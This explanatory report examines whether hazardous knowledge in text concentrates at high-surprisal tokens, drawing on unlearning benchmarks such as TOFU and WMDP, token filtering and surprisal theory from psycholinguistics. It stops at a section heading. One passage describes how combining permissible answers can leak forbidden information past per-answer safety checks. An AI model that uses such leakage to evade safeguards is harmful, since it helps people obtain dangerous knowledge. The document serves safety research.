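# Does Dangerous Knowledge in Text Sit at High-Surprisal Tokens?

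## The question, and how a model's uncertainty is measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts them one at a time. Training on huge collections of text teaches it facts as well as grammar. Some of what it learns is hazardous knowledge, meaning facts or procedures that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Developers want to remove that knowledge, or prevent the model from learning it, without affecting its other abilities.

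Few of the tokens in a text about a dangerous subject express anything dangerous. Most are articles, prepositions, common verbs and repeated names, the kinds of words a text on any subject needs. Much of the effect of an intervention that treats every token alike therefore falls on ordinary language. Several research groups have instead tried to act mainly on knowledge tokens, the ones that express the targeted content. The rest are structural tokens, which serve grammar or repeat the question and would appear with or without the targeted knowledge.

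Acting on some tokens more than others requires a locator, a rule that gives each token a score. The model's uncertainty is an attractive candidate because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so measuring uncertainty takes almost no extra computation. The choice is also intuitive. A function word such as "the" usually has few plausible alternatives at its position, while a name such as "Carmen" could have been any of many names. If that pattern holds in general, the positions where a model is uncertain should be the positions where a text states its facts. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) turn this intuition into a removal method in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*. The question here is whether the pattern holds well enough to guide the removal of dangerous knowledge.

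### Why training can single out tokens

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their toy model has only four candidates for the next token, and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During training the true next token is already there in the text. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to it. The model then continues with the correct token in its context, whatever it predicted, and the procedure repeats at the next position. For a text of $T$ tokens the loss is the average

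$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower $L$.

Because this loss is a sum with one term per token, a developer can select individual tokens and drop their terms, shrink them or flip their signs. The model still uses the whole text as context for the terms that remain.

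In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) used this freedom to make ordinary training more efficient. They first tracked the loss of individual tokens while a model with about one billion parameters trained further on mathematical web pages. Loss fell markedly for only 26% of tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% (probably, they suggest, because the text at those points is inherently unpredictable), and rose for 12%. They then restricted training to the 60% or 70% of tokens, depending on the model, with the largest surprisal difference between the model in training and a reference model already trained on good mathematical text. They wanted to teach mathematics faster, but a developer can use the same method to withhold a subject.

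### Surprisal, entropy and confidence

Three measures of uncertainty recur in this literature, and all of them come from the same list of probabilities. Confidence is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$c_t = p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

$$s_t = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

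A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In the toy example "all" has a surprisal of about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6. Surprisals add up along a text, so the surprisal of a word that the model reads in several pieces is the sum over its pieces. Apart from the base of the logarithm, surprisal is exactly the per-token training loss. (Psycholinguists use the same quantity to explain why some words take longer to read.)

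Entropy is the average surprisal over all the candidates at a position, each weighted by its own probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log_2 p(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, the full set of tokens the model can produce. For the four candidates above it comes to about 1.75 bits.

Confidence and surprisal carry the same information in different units, so ranking tokens from least to most confident also ranks them from most to least surprising. Entropy does not depend on which token actually came next, and two positions with the same surprisal can have very different entropy. For example, if the actual token had a probability of 0.5, the remaining 0.5 could all go to one other token or be split equally among eight, which would give higher entropy. Entropy can also be low where surprisal is high, as at a misprint, where the model is nearly certain of one word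 but the text contains another.

| Probability of the actual token | Where the remaining probability lies | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one rival at 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | eight rivals at 0.0625 each | 1 bit | 2.5 bits |
| 0.01 | one rival at 0.9, nine at 0.01 each | 6.6 bits | 0.8 bits |

Koh and colleagues give the general limits. For a fixed confidence $p$, entropy is lowest when one rival takes all the remaining probability and highest when every other token in the vocabulary shares it equally:

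$$H_{\min} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad H_{\max} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{|V|-1}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, entropy can range from 1 bit to about 8.8 bits. They take this as a reason to prefer entropy to confidence as a locator. This range means entropy can distinguish positions that confidence cannot, but whether that distinction has anything to do with knowledge has to be measured.

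These numbers all depend on the model and the preceding passage as well as the token itself. Entropy also depends on a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by this number before converting them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from roughly 0.45 to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 gives each of the four candidates a probability close to a quarter. Koh and colleagues tuned the temperature separately for each model and task, and settled on values between 0.7 and 1.5 on their main benchmark.

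### Two interventions that need a locator

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. The developer supplies a forget set, the texts whose content should go, and usually a retain set, texts on which performance should stay as it was. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, took the most direct route and reversed the training objective: on passages the model should forget, they raised the loss instead of lowering it. The field knows this as gradient ascent. In a form that allows for selection, the forgetting loss for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens is

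$$L_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Training pushes this quantity down, which makes the answer's tokens less probable. The weight $\omega_i$ sets how hard it pushes on token $i$. With every weight at 1 the formula is plain gradient ascent. The full objective adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda L_{\text{forget}},$$

with $\lambda$ fixing the balance between forgetting and keeping.

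One unlearning benchmark asks which genre Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, writes in. The answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Only the last two of its ten words carry the fact. Four others repeat her name or the question's "genre" and "predominantly", and the remaining four add little. Using plain gradient ascent to remove the fact from a model's weights lowers the probability of all ten words, so it also makes the model less likely to write "in the genre of", a phrase that is useful elsewhere.

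*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways to set token weights. Hard selection gives the chosen tokens a weight of 1 and all others 0, while soft weighting gives each token a weight that rises with its score. Koh and colleagues use soft weights proportional to entropy, rescaled so that the weights in an answer sum to its length in tokens. This keeps the overall strength of the update about the same and changes only how it is distributed among tokens.

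Token filtering acts earlier, preventing the model from learning from selected tokens during its original training so that the knowledge never forms. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested two versions. In loss masking, the model still reads the selected tokens as context, but their terms are dropped from the loss. Removal also replaces each selected token with a placeholder, which hides the content completely but leaves gaps in the context. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show truly dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to keep medical knowledge out while preserving biology. They selected tokens with a trained classifier rather than an uncertainty score. A filter based on uncertainty would have to use another model's scores, because the model it protects does not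 exist yet or has barely begun to learn.

### The two main benchmarks

Most of the unlearning evidence comes from two tests with opposite strengths. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers on each. They specified attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, because an early version without them kept producing book titles containing "echoes" and "whispers". Since the authors do not exist, no model can have read about them before. The experimenter trains a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs, computing the loss only on the answer tokens, and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%).

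TOFU scores the result in two ways. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of what the model should retain, covering the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general world facts. Because the mean is harmonic, one near-zero result makes the whole score low. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. For each model and question, it takes the ratio of the probability of false answers to that of a reworded true answer. The score is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the two models' ratios follow the same distribution. Above 0.05, the test doesn't reliably distinguish the models.

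TOFU is also useful here because its answers are short enough for people to mark the words that matter. Koh and colleagues used such annotations from earlier work by Yang and colleagues to check where their own weights fell. TOFU's limitation is that a model learns its facts in a few passes over short, uniform answers, which is very different from how it learns virology or computer security from thousands of scattered documents.

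WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, comes closer to the real concern. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled expert-written questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 3,668 of them in the conference version. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing sensitive information, the experts asked about precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues also checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

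The forget set here consists of documents on the relevant subjects, not the test questions, and a general-knowledge exam called MMLU measures what the model keeps. Later experiments, such as those in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), still use WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. But the test only records a choice among four answers, so a drop in accuracy is evidence about an unlearning method as a whole and very weak evidence about whether the method chose the right tokens.

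### Precision, recall and AUROC

Judging a locator directly requires a text with labelled tokens. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are knowledge tokens, and recall is the share of knowledge tokens that the locator flags. If a text has 1,000 tokens, 100 of which carry knowledge, and a locator flags 260 tokens, 80 of them correctly, its recall is 80% and its precision is 31%. The 20 missed tokens may leave the knowledge in place, and the 180 false alarms damage ordinary language.

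Most locators give each token a graded score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a token is flagged. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall but usually reduces precision. Rathi and Radford varied theirs so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. They inferred recall from the models' loss on medical text (higher loss meant the model had learned less medicine) and precision from the loss on biology text (lower loss meant the filter had done less unintended damage to the model's knowledge of biology).

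AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates knowledge tokens from structural ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen knowledge token scores higher than a randomly chosen structural one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank structural tokens above knowledge tokens. Because it compares one token of each kind, AUROC does not depend on how rare knowledge tokens are. The locator in the example, treated as a yes-or-no score, has an AUROC of 0.8 even though more than two thirds of the tokens it flags are structural.

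### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"Dangerous knowledge sits at high-surprisal tokens" can mean that most high-surprisal tokens carry knowledge (precision) or that most knowledge tokens have high surprisal (recall). Either can be true while the other is false. Suppose only 30 tokens in the 1,000-token text have high surprisal, and 27 of them carry knowledge. Precision is 90%, but an intervention guided by surprisal would miss the other 73 of the 100 knowledge tokens. Now suppose 400 tokens have high surprisal, including 90 of the knowledge tokens. Recall is 90%, but more than three quarters of the high-surprisal tokens are ordinary language. A useful locator needs both claims to hold at the same threshold, since flagging every token would give perfect recall.

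Both claims are also stronger than a claim of correlation. In the second case, a high-surprisal token is more than twice as likely as a random one to carry knowledge (22.5% against 10%), but most high-surprisal tokens still carry none. Koh and colleagues write that informative tokens "tend to have higher entropy", which is a claim of correlation and could be true even if neither stronger claim is.

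Precision may be low because a text can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to its facts. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) shows a TOFU answer about an author's parents in which some of the entropy weight falls on "respectable", "both" and "had". Other wordings were possible there, but these words conveyed nothing specific to the author. Recall may also be low, since a model may predict a fact easily because it has learned it well. Wu and Zhou, who use entropy as one of two signals, acknowledge that deeply memorized facts may have low entropy, and they rely on the other signal to catch them.

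## What dangerous knowledge in a text consists of

Computing precision, recall and AUROC requires labels for which tokens in a text carry the targeted knowledge. These labels are easy to assign for the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, but it is much less clear that a page of laboratory instructions has a correct labeling. If it doesn't, no method can locate the right tokens, whether or not it uses surprisal.

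Token selection works only if the targeted knowledge sits in a small part of the text that a developer can separate from the rest. Under this separability premise, making the model unable to predict the selected tokens should remove the knowledge without removing anything the model ought to keep. *Learning What to Forget* formalizes the premise as an assumption about conflict between forgetting and retaining, and lists the relevant kinds of token: names, dates, quantities, rare identifiers and phrases that state an attribute. This list describes the knowledge in a biography fairly well, but whether it also describes hazardous knowledge depends on the form that knowledge takes.

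### Facts, procedures and combinations

An isolated fact links a thing to a value, such as an author to a genre or a dish to a cooking time. In "a small egg takes five minutes to soft-boil", the fact depends on "five", because another number would make the sentence false but still grammatical. Both halves of the premise hold reasonably well here, since a model could lose "five" in this context and still be able to count.

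A procedure is a series of steps whose order and conditions matter. For example, an instruction for tempering dark chocolate might read, "Melt it to 45 °C, cool it to 27 °C while stirring, then warm it to 31 °C before pouring." A locator that found the three temperatures would capture much of the instruction's value. But if the same steps were reordered so that the cook poured at 45 °C, the chocolate would set dull and streaky, although hardly a word would have changed. Part of the knowledge is in the sequence, which no single token expresses, and part is in "while", "then" and "before", which any annotator of a biography would mark as structural.

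Some procedures depend on a few specific details. A cook who knows everything about tempering chocolate except the temperatures will probably fail, so removing those numbers from the text might be enough to prevent success, and the premise roughly holds. It fails when the hard part is judging when to move to the next step. The instruction "Stir until the custard coats the back of a spoon" states the recipe's critical condition entirely in ordinary words.

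A combination is a set of statements that are harmless separately but together let a reader infer something that appears in none of them. Suppose a cyclist learns from one page of a repair manual that the left pedal has a left-hand thread, and from another that a left-hand thread loosens clockwise. The cyclist can now work out that a stuck left pedal comes off by turning it clockwise, although that conclusion appears on neither page. Because the conclusion has no tokens to delete, anyone who wanted to keep it from readers would have to delete one of the two statements, and both are useful for other repairs.

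*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that store notes about their users, includes requests of this type. In one, the user tells the assistant to delete how long the user has lived in their current home. The dialogue never states this, but the assistant can infer it from the moving date. To comply fully, the assistant would have to delete the moving date, which the user did not mention in the request, or stop making the inference. The benchmark covers only stored notes, but the same difficulty arises with a model's weights, which contain no list of notes to inspect.

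### What published work takes the target to be

TOFU tests isolated facts almost by construction. Maini and colleagues built each biography from preset attributes, so an annotator who marks answer spans in TOFU is largely recovering those attributes. This is the most favourable case for token selection, and success on it is evidence only about isolated facts.

WMDP defines its target by topic. For biology, Li and colleagues used as the forget set the research papers from which experts had drawn the test questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored 9 or more. Their rating instructions distinguished information from procedure by requiring enough clear technical detail for a reader to act on, which excluded textbook material on the same subject that lacked such detail. They applied this test to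 whole passages and did not mark the tokens inside them. Rathi and Radford, in their medical filtering study, chose an intermediate unit and marked medical phrases within documents of any kind.

In WMDP, the test measures a different kind of knowledge than the developer removes. The cybersecurity forget set consists of detailed instructions, but a model can answer most of the test questions from individual facts. A method could therefore lower the score by disrupting facts while leaving a procedure largely usable, or disrupt the procedure while leaving the score largely unchanged.

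More recent work has mostly not separated facts from procedures. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats the unlearning of dangerous "factual or procedural knowledge" as one line of research, measured mainly by WMDP-style tests, and bases its own method on studies of how models recall facts. There seems to be no published comparison in which researchers remove hazardous facts and hazardous procedures from the same model and score the loss of each separately.

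### Facts and procedures depend on different training documents

The best evidence that the distinction matters inside a model comes from harmless material. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) examined which training documents made a model's answers more likely. It tested two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, or linear equations.

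Ruis and colleagues estimated each document's effect with influence functions, because retraining a model without each document in turn would take too much compute. Influence functions approximate how much the log-probability of a given answer would change if a document's weight in training changed. The researchers divided each score by the answer's total surprisal so that they could compare long answers with short ones, then ranked 5 million documents of 512 tokens each for every question.

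For the factual questions, the researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure (for example, the year the Beinecke Library opened). For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A random part of the sample did contain documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents had not ranked among the influential ones, so the low figures were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

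Documents that demonstrated the method ranked high instead. For the slope questions, code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation.

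This is a problem for the separability premise. Quantities are among the tokens supposed to carry the targeted knowledge, yet in a worked example of a slope calculation the quantities don't matter. The examples share a method, and a model can learn it from any of them. Deleting the specific tokens from one text, or even from a whole forget set, may leave a procedure intact if enough other documents demonstrate it. This is an inference from the study rather than a result, because Ruis and colleagues scored documents, not tokens.

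The study also covered only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, so the models might depend on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such elementary arithmetic, and point out that control questions with similar wording but no reasoning mostly did not produce the correlations. A more important limit for this report is that the study uses "procedural knowledge" to mean a method the model carries out on new inputs. Hazardous knowledge could take that form, or it could be a protocol that the model has memorised and recites step by step. The study did not test recited protocols, which may behave more like long facts.

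### Harm that no single statement contains

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, examined combinations in the answers of deployed models. Their concern is a person who never receives a forbidden answer but can infer one from several permissible answers. A safety check that classifies each answer separately will miss this, so they measured the change in the person's belief. If $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities the person gives to the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange, the leakage is

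$$p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The logarithm is the fall in the surprisal of the forbidden answer. The factor in front of it lowers the leakage when the person still doubts the answer at the end. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 has the same logarithm as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, but the leakage is about 2.9 bits in the first case and 0.03 bits in the second.

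Glukhov and colleagues tested this on WMDP questions in biology and chemistry, using a second language model in place of the person. Together, the permissible answers leaked more information than a standard technique for forcing a model to give forbidden answers, and the difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. They also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage must make the model less useful to honest users.

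Surprisal can therefore reflect this kind of danger, but only once someone has specified the forbidden answer, and it then gives one number for the whole exchange. That number is hard to divide among tokens. A cyclist who reads either page of the bicycle manual alone learns nothing about which way to turn the left pedal, but one who reads both can work it out. A per-token score computed from a single text can't capture this kind of relation, and the two statements may well be in different documents.

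Even an isolated fact with a clear answer span in a text may not be cleanly separable inside a model, because the model can reach the same fact by several routes. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods with direct questions and with questions that require several linked facts, using both real and fictional knowledge. How well a method worked varied substantially with the route. In several cases, accuracy on certain multi-step questions was higher after unlearning than before.

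In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, which is usually local, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge and are therefore spread more widely through its parameters. They argue that even after successful unlearning, a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it kept. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because its target is a specific, identifiable piece of data. This is a position paper that reasons from earlier work. It gives a reason to expect such rebuilding but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

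### The same knowledge in good and bad hands

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. This problem differs from combination because a dual-use statement can be complete and easy to locate. Barez and colleagues give the example of details about software vulnerabilities, which defenders need to repair systems and attackers can exploit. They add that a model without this knowledge may be worse at recognising similar flaws and avoiding them in its own work. They treat dual use as a basic limit on what unlearning can do for safety, and suggest controlling who can access some knowledge.

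Dangerous knowledge is hard for a locator to find because the label depends on something outside the text. Two annotators could agree about what a sentence means and still disagree about whether a model should know it. The second half of the premise then fails even when the first holds, because the developer can find the tokens and remove the knowledge, but the model loses something it ought to keep.

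In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) measured how well current methods handle this kind of overlap. They collected 2,583 harmful texts on 68 concepts, such as encryption and automation, and paired each with a benign text on the same concept. They trained models on both halves, then applied unlearning to the harmful half. A judge model scored how helpful the resulting models' answers were on benign questions and how harmful they were on harmful ones. The gap between the two scores measured separation.

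On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best of four unlearning methods reached a separation of 0.31. A model trained only on the benign half reached 0.62, so the benign uses did not depend on learning the harmful ones. The choice of model affected which concepts separated well more than the choice of method did. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. How hard a concept is to separate therefore does not seem to be a fixed property of its vocabulary.

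None of the four methods chose tokens by uncertainty, so a good token selector might still do better. It would have to distinguish harmful texts from benign ones that cover the same subjects and share much of the same vocabulary. Kale and Harris also left out catastrophic hazards such as bioterrorism. Different models wrote the harmful and benign texts, and the resulting differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart than they would be in practice.

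### When a topic can stand in for the hazard

Developers may not need to find the dangerous step. If an attacker needs expert knowledge of a topic and few other people do, a developer can remove the hazard by removing the whole topic. Li and colleagues designed WMDP on this principle, and the similar results on their unreleased, more sensitive questions support it for biology. Removing the topic also answers the objection about combinations, at least in part, because a person who lacks the components cannot assemble them.

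The reply works only to the extent that the topic and the hazard overlap. Li and colleagues think some categories of biological knowledge, such as the history of past weapons programmes, are mainly useful for attack, and that removing them from a model would do little harm. They consider most cybersecurity knowledge useful for both attack and defence. They did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which removing all of high school chemistry to stop a model from deriving something dangerous would probably be too broad.

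The proxy also changes a locator's target from danger to the vocabulary of a topic, which is far easier to label. The locator will flag many technical terms that pose no risk and miss a critical condition stated in plain words, like the custard on the spoon.

Li and colleagues' results show that removing hazardous knowledge can also remove ordinary knowledge. They used a method called CUT, which alters a model's internal activations on hazardous texts and is meant to preserve them on ordinary ones. On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing. Accuracy on college biology fell only slightly, from 65.3% to 64.6%. But accuracy on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which means the model lost textbook knowledge of viruses along with the hazardous part. On the larger Yi-34B, accuracy on computer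 security fell from 84.0% to 46.0%. Overall MMLU accuracy hardly reflects such losses because it covers dozens of subjects; for Zephyr it went from 58.5% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on Zephyr with three harmless subjects, which makes the role of the topic's boundary easier to see:

| Subject removed | Accuracy on it, before and after | Neighbouring subject to keep | Accuracy on the neighbour, before and after |
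|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% |

The method removed physics with almost no loss in mathematics, though the model's mathematics was weak to begin with. It could not remove law without also removing jurisprudence. Part of the damage may come from the retain set. In the hazardous domains it was general Wikipedia text, which gives the method little information about the boundary between virology and related subjects. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets from closely related subjects, but found that CUT worked better with text unlike the forget set, because related text risked reteaching the model the removed knowledge.

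The loss can extend well beyond neighbouring subjects. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) took keywords from harmful texts and wrote harmless questions around them. For example, if a harmful sentence contained "mix", a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The unlearned models gave answers of the lowest possible quality, often gibberish, to as many as 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them. When the researchers trained another model to search for failures on unrelated subjects, the figure reached 98.7%. Because that search targeted failures, its result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

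These methods acted on whole texts, and a selector that skipped "mix" might avoid some of the damage. Repairing the damage afterwards is difficult. When Ko and colleagues added the failed questions to the retain set and ran the unlearning again, new failures appeared elsewhere.

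## What surprisal theory says, and whose surprise it measures

Psycholinguists, who study how people understand language, used surprisal to explain reading speed long before anyone used it to choose tokens for unlearning. Their work also gives the best theoretical reason to expect dangerous knowledge at high-surprisal tokens. Under certain assumptions, a word's surprisal equals how much the word changes a reader's beliefs. Since learning also means changing beliefs, surprisal and knowledge seem naturally linked. How far the link holds depends on what the beliefs are about and who is reading.

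### Effort as the cost of ruling things out

In the middle of a sentence, many grammatical structures are still possible, and each new word rules some of them out. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, Hale (2001) proposed that a word is hard to read when the structures it rules out had a large share of the probability. This idea became known as surprisal theory.

Hale worked with a grammar whose rules have probabilities, estimated from 500 sentences of newspaper text. After each word, the program adds up the probabilities of all the structures that still fit. If this sum is $\alpha_{\text{before}}$ before a word and $\alpha_{\text{after}}$ after it, the predicted effort is

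$$\log_2 \frac{\alpha_{\text{before}}}{\alpha_{\text{after}}},$$

which is the word's surprisal.

The standard example is "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most people take "raced" as the main verb and stumble at "fell", where they have to reinterpret the sentence as describing a horse that someone raced past the barn. In Hale's small grammar, "fell" has a surprisal of 5.9 bits, and no earlier word has more than 1 bit. Changing the preceding words can change a word's surprisal even when the sentence's meaning stays the same. In "the banker told about the buy-back resigned", the last word has a surprisal of 6.7 bits. Adding "who was" before "told" makes the structure clear earlier and lowers the figure to 5.9 bits.

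With a larger grammar and vocabulary, "banker" and "buy-back" each had a surprisal of about 12 bits, and "resigned" had about 13. The scores alone don't show why each word is surprising. The two nouns are surprising mainly because many other nouns could have appeared there, while much of the surprisal of "resigned" comes from the awkward grammar.

### Surprisal as the size of a belief update

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same measure from a different starting point. Levy's reader has a probability for every complete structure $T$ that the sentence might turn out to have, where a structure includes all the words as well as their analysis. Each word makes the reader revise these probabilities, and the effort is the size of the revision. Levy measured it with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

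$$D = \sum_T P_{\text{after}}(T)\,\log_2\frac{P_{\text{after}}(T)}{P_{\text{before}}(T)}.$$

The proof that this equals surprisal is short. A new word eliminates every structure that doesn't contain it at that position. The remaining structures had a combined probability of $p$, which is just the probability of the word. To make their probabilities sum to 1 again, the reader divides each of them by $p$. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore $1/p$ for every remaining structure, and it can come out of the sum:

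$$D = \log_2\frac{1}{p}\,\sum_T P_{\text{after}}(T) = -\log_2 p.$$

Suppose a reader of "The kettle is" expects "boiling" with probability 0.5, and "empty" and "broken" with probability 0.25 each. If the next word is "empty", every structure containing it becomes four times as probable, so the update and the surprisal are both 2 bits.

The result requires that the context outside the sentence stays the same while the reader processes the word. It also requires that each structure fixes the exact words, so that a structure either fits what the reader has seen or doesn't. The second requirement matters more here, because someone worried about dangerous knowledge cares about what the reader thinks the text means, and a writer can usually express one meaning in several ways.

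Vigly, in *The Cost of Information*, worked out what happens without that requirement. If $z$ stands for the meaning, the surprisal of a word $w$ splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$-\log_2 p(w) = D\big(p(z \mid w)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid w)}\big[-\log_2 p(w \mid z)\big].$$

The first part of a word's surprisal is the change in the reader's beliefs about meaning. The second is how surprising the exact form of the word remains once the reader knows the meaning. In Vigly's toy example, a reader sees the misprint "langauge" in a sentence about loving the quaint English language. The reader had given "countryside" a probability of 3/4 and "language" 1/4, and the chance of this particular misprint of "language" is 1/8. The surprisal is 5 bits, of which 2 come from the change in beliefs about the meaning and 3 from the spelling.

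Vigly also tested this on people, using expected and unexpected words with and without misprints. Language models gave every misprinted word a high surprisal, but readers slowed down relatively little at a misprint in an expected word and much more at one in an unexpected word. Synonyms should have a similar effect in ordinary text, since part of the surprisal of "large" may arise only because the writer could have chosen "big".

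Surprisal is therefore an upper limit on how much a word changes a reader's beliefs about meaning. A low-surprisal token cannot change those beliefs much, but a high-surprisal token may or may not. The limit applies only to the reader whose probabilities were used to calculate it. If a model can already predict the text of a procedure, the tokens have low surprisal for the model, but a person who has never seen the procedure might still learn a great deal from them.

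Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world can affect predicted effort only by changing the word's probability. Two models that give words the same probabilities therefore make identical predictions, even if their internal workings are different. This is convenient for psycholinguists, who can test the theory without first settling how the mind represents grammar. It is a drawback for someone looking for knowledge tokens, who needs to know why a word was improbable.

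### What reading times show

Researchers usually test the theory in one of two ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the delay. In eye-tracking studies, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word of a normal text. Researchers then check whether surprisal predicts these times better than simple properties such as word length.

Until the 2010s, it was unclear how reading time changed as words became very improbable, because researchers usually measured predictability by asking people to complete a sentence. After "The children went outside to", more than 90% of them write "play". This method can't reliably distinguish probabilities below about 5 or 10%, and most words in real text are less predictable than that. In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) instead estimated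 the probabilities with a language model and compared them with two large sets of reading times. They found a logarithmic relation over six orders of magnitude, from almost certain words to one-in-a-million ones. Each tenfold fall in probability adds about the same amount of time, so a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds about as much reading time as a fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) disputed this. They proposed that readers partly activate each possible next word in proportion to its probability, which would make reading time fall linearly as probability rises. Differences in probability between very improbable words would then hardly affect reading time. Their self-paced reading study, which used carefully controlled sentences, supported a linear relationship.

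The larger studies since then support a logarithmic effect. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, combined six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. They estimated surprisal with five language models, fitted several possible curves, and tested each curve on data not used for fitting. Overall, the logarithmic curve did better than both a straight line in probability and curves that rise even faster for improbable words. A faster rise would have supported the idea that speakers try to spread information evenly. When they reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's data with surprisal from a small model, GPT-2, they again found that a logarithmic curve fitted better. An eye-tracking replication by Buggy and colleagues in 2026 also found a logarithmic effect, and FORRT's register of replications,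 in its entry *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, lists the outcome for the original result as "failed".

The evidence supports the basic claim that people spend more time on words with higher surprisal, and small differences between rare words affect reading time. But Shain and colleagues also found that GPT-2 predicted reading times substantially better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and is much better at predicting text.

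### Better models can be worse stand-ins for readers

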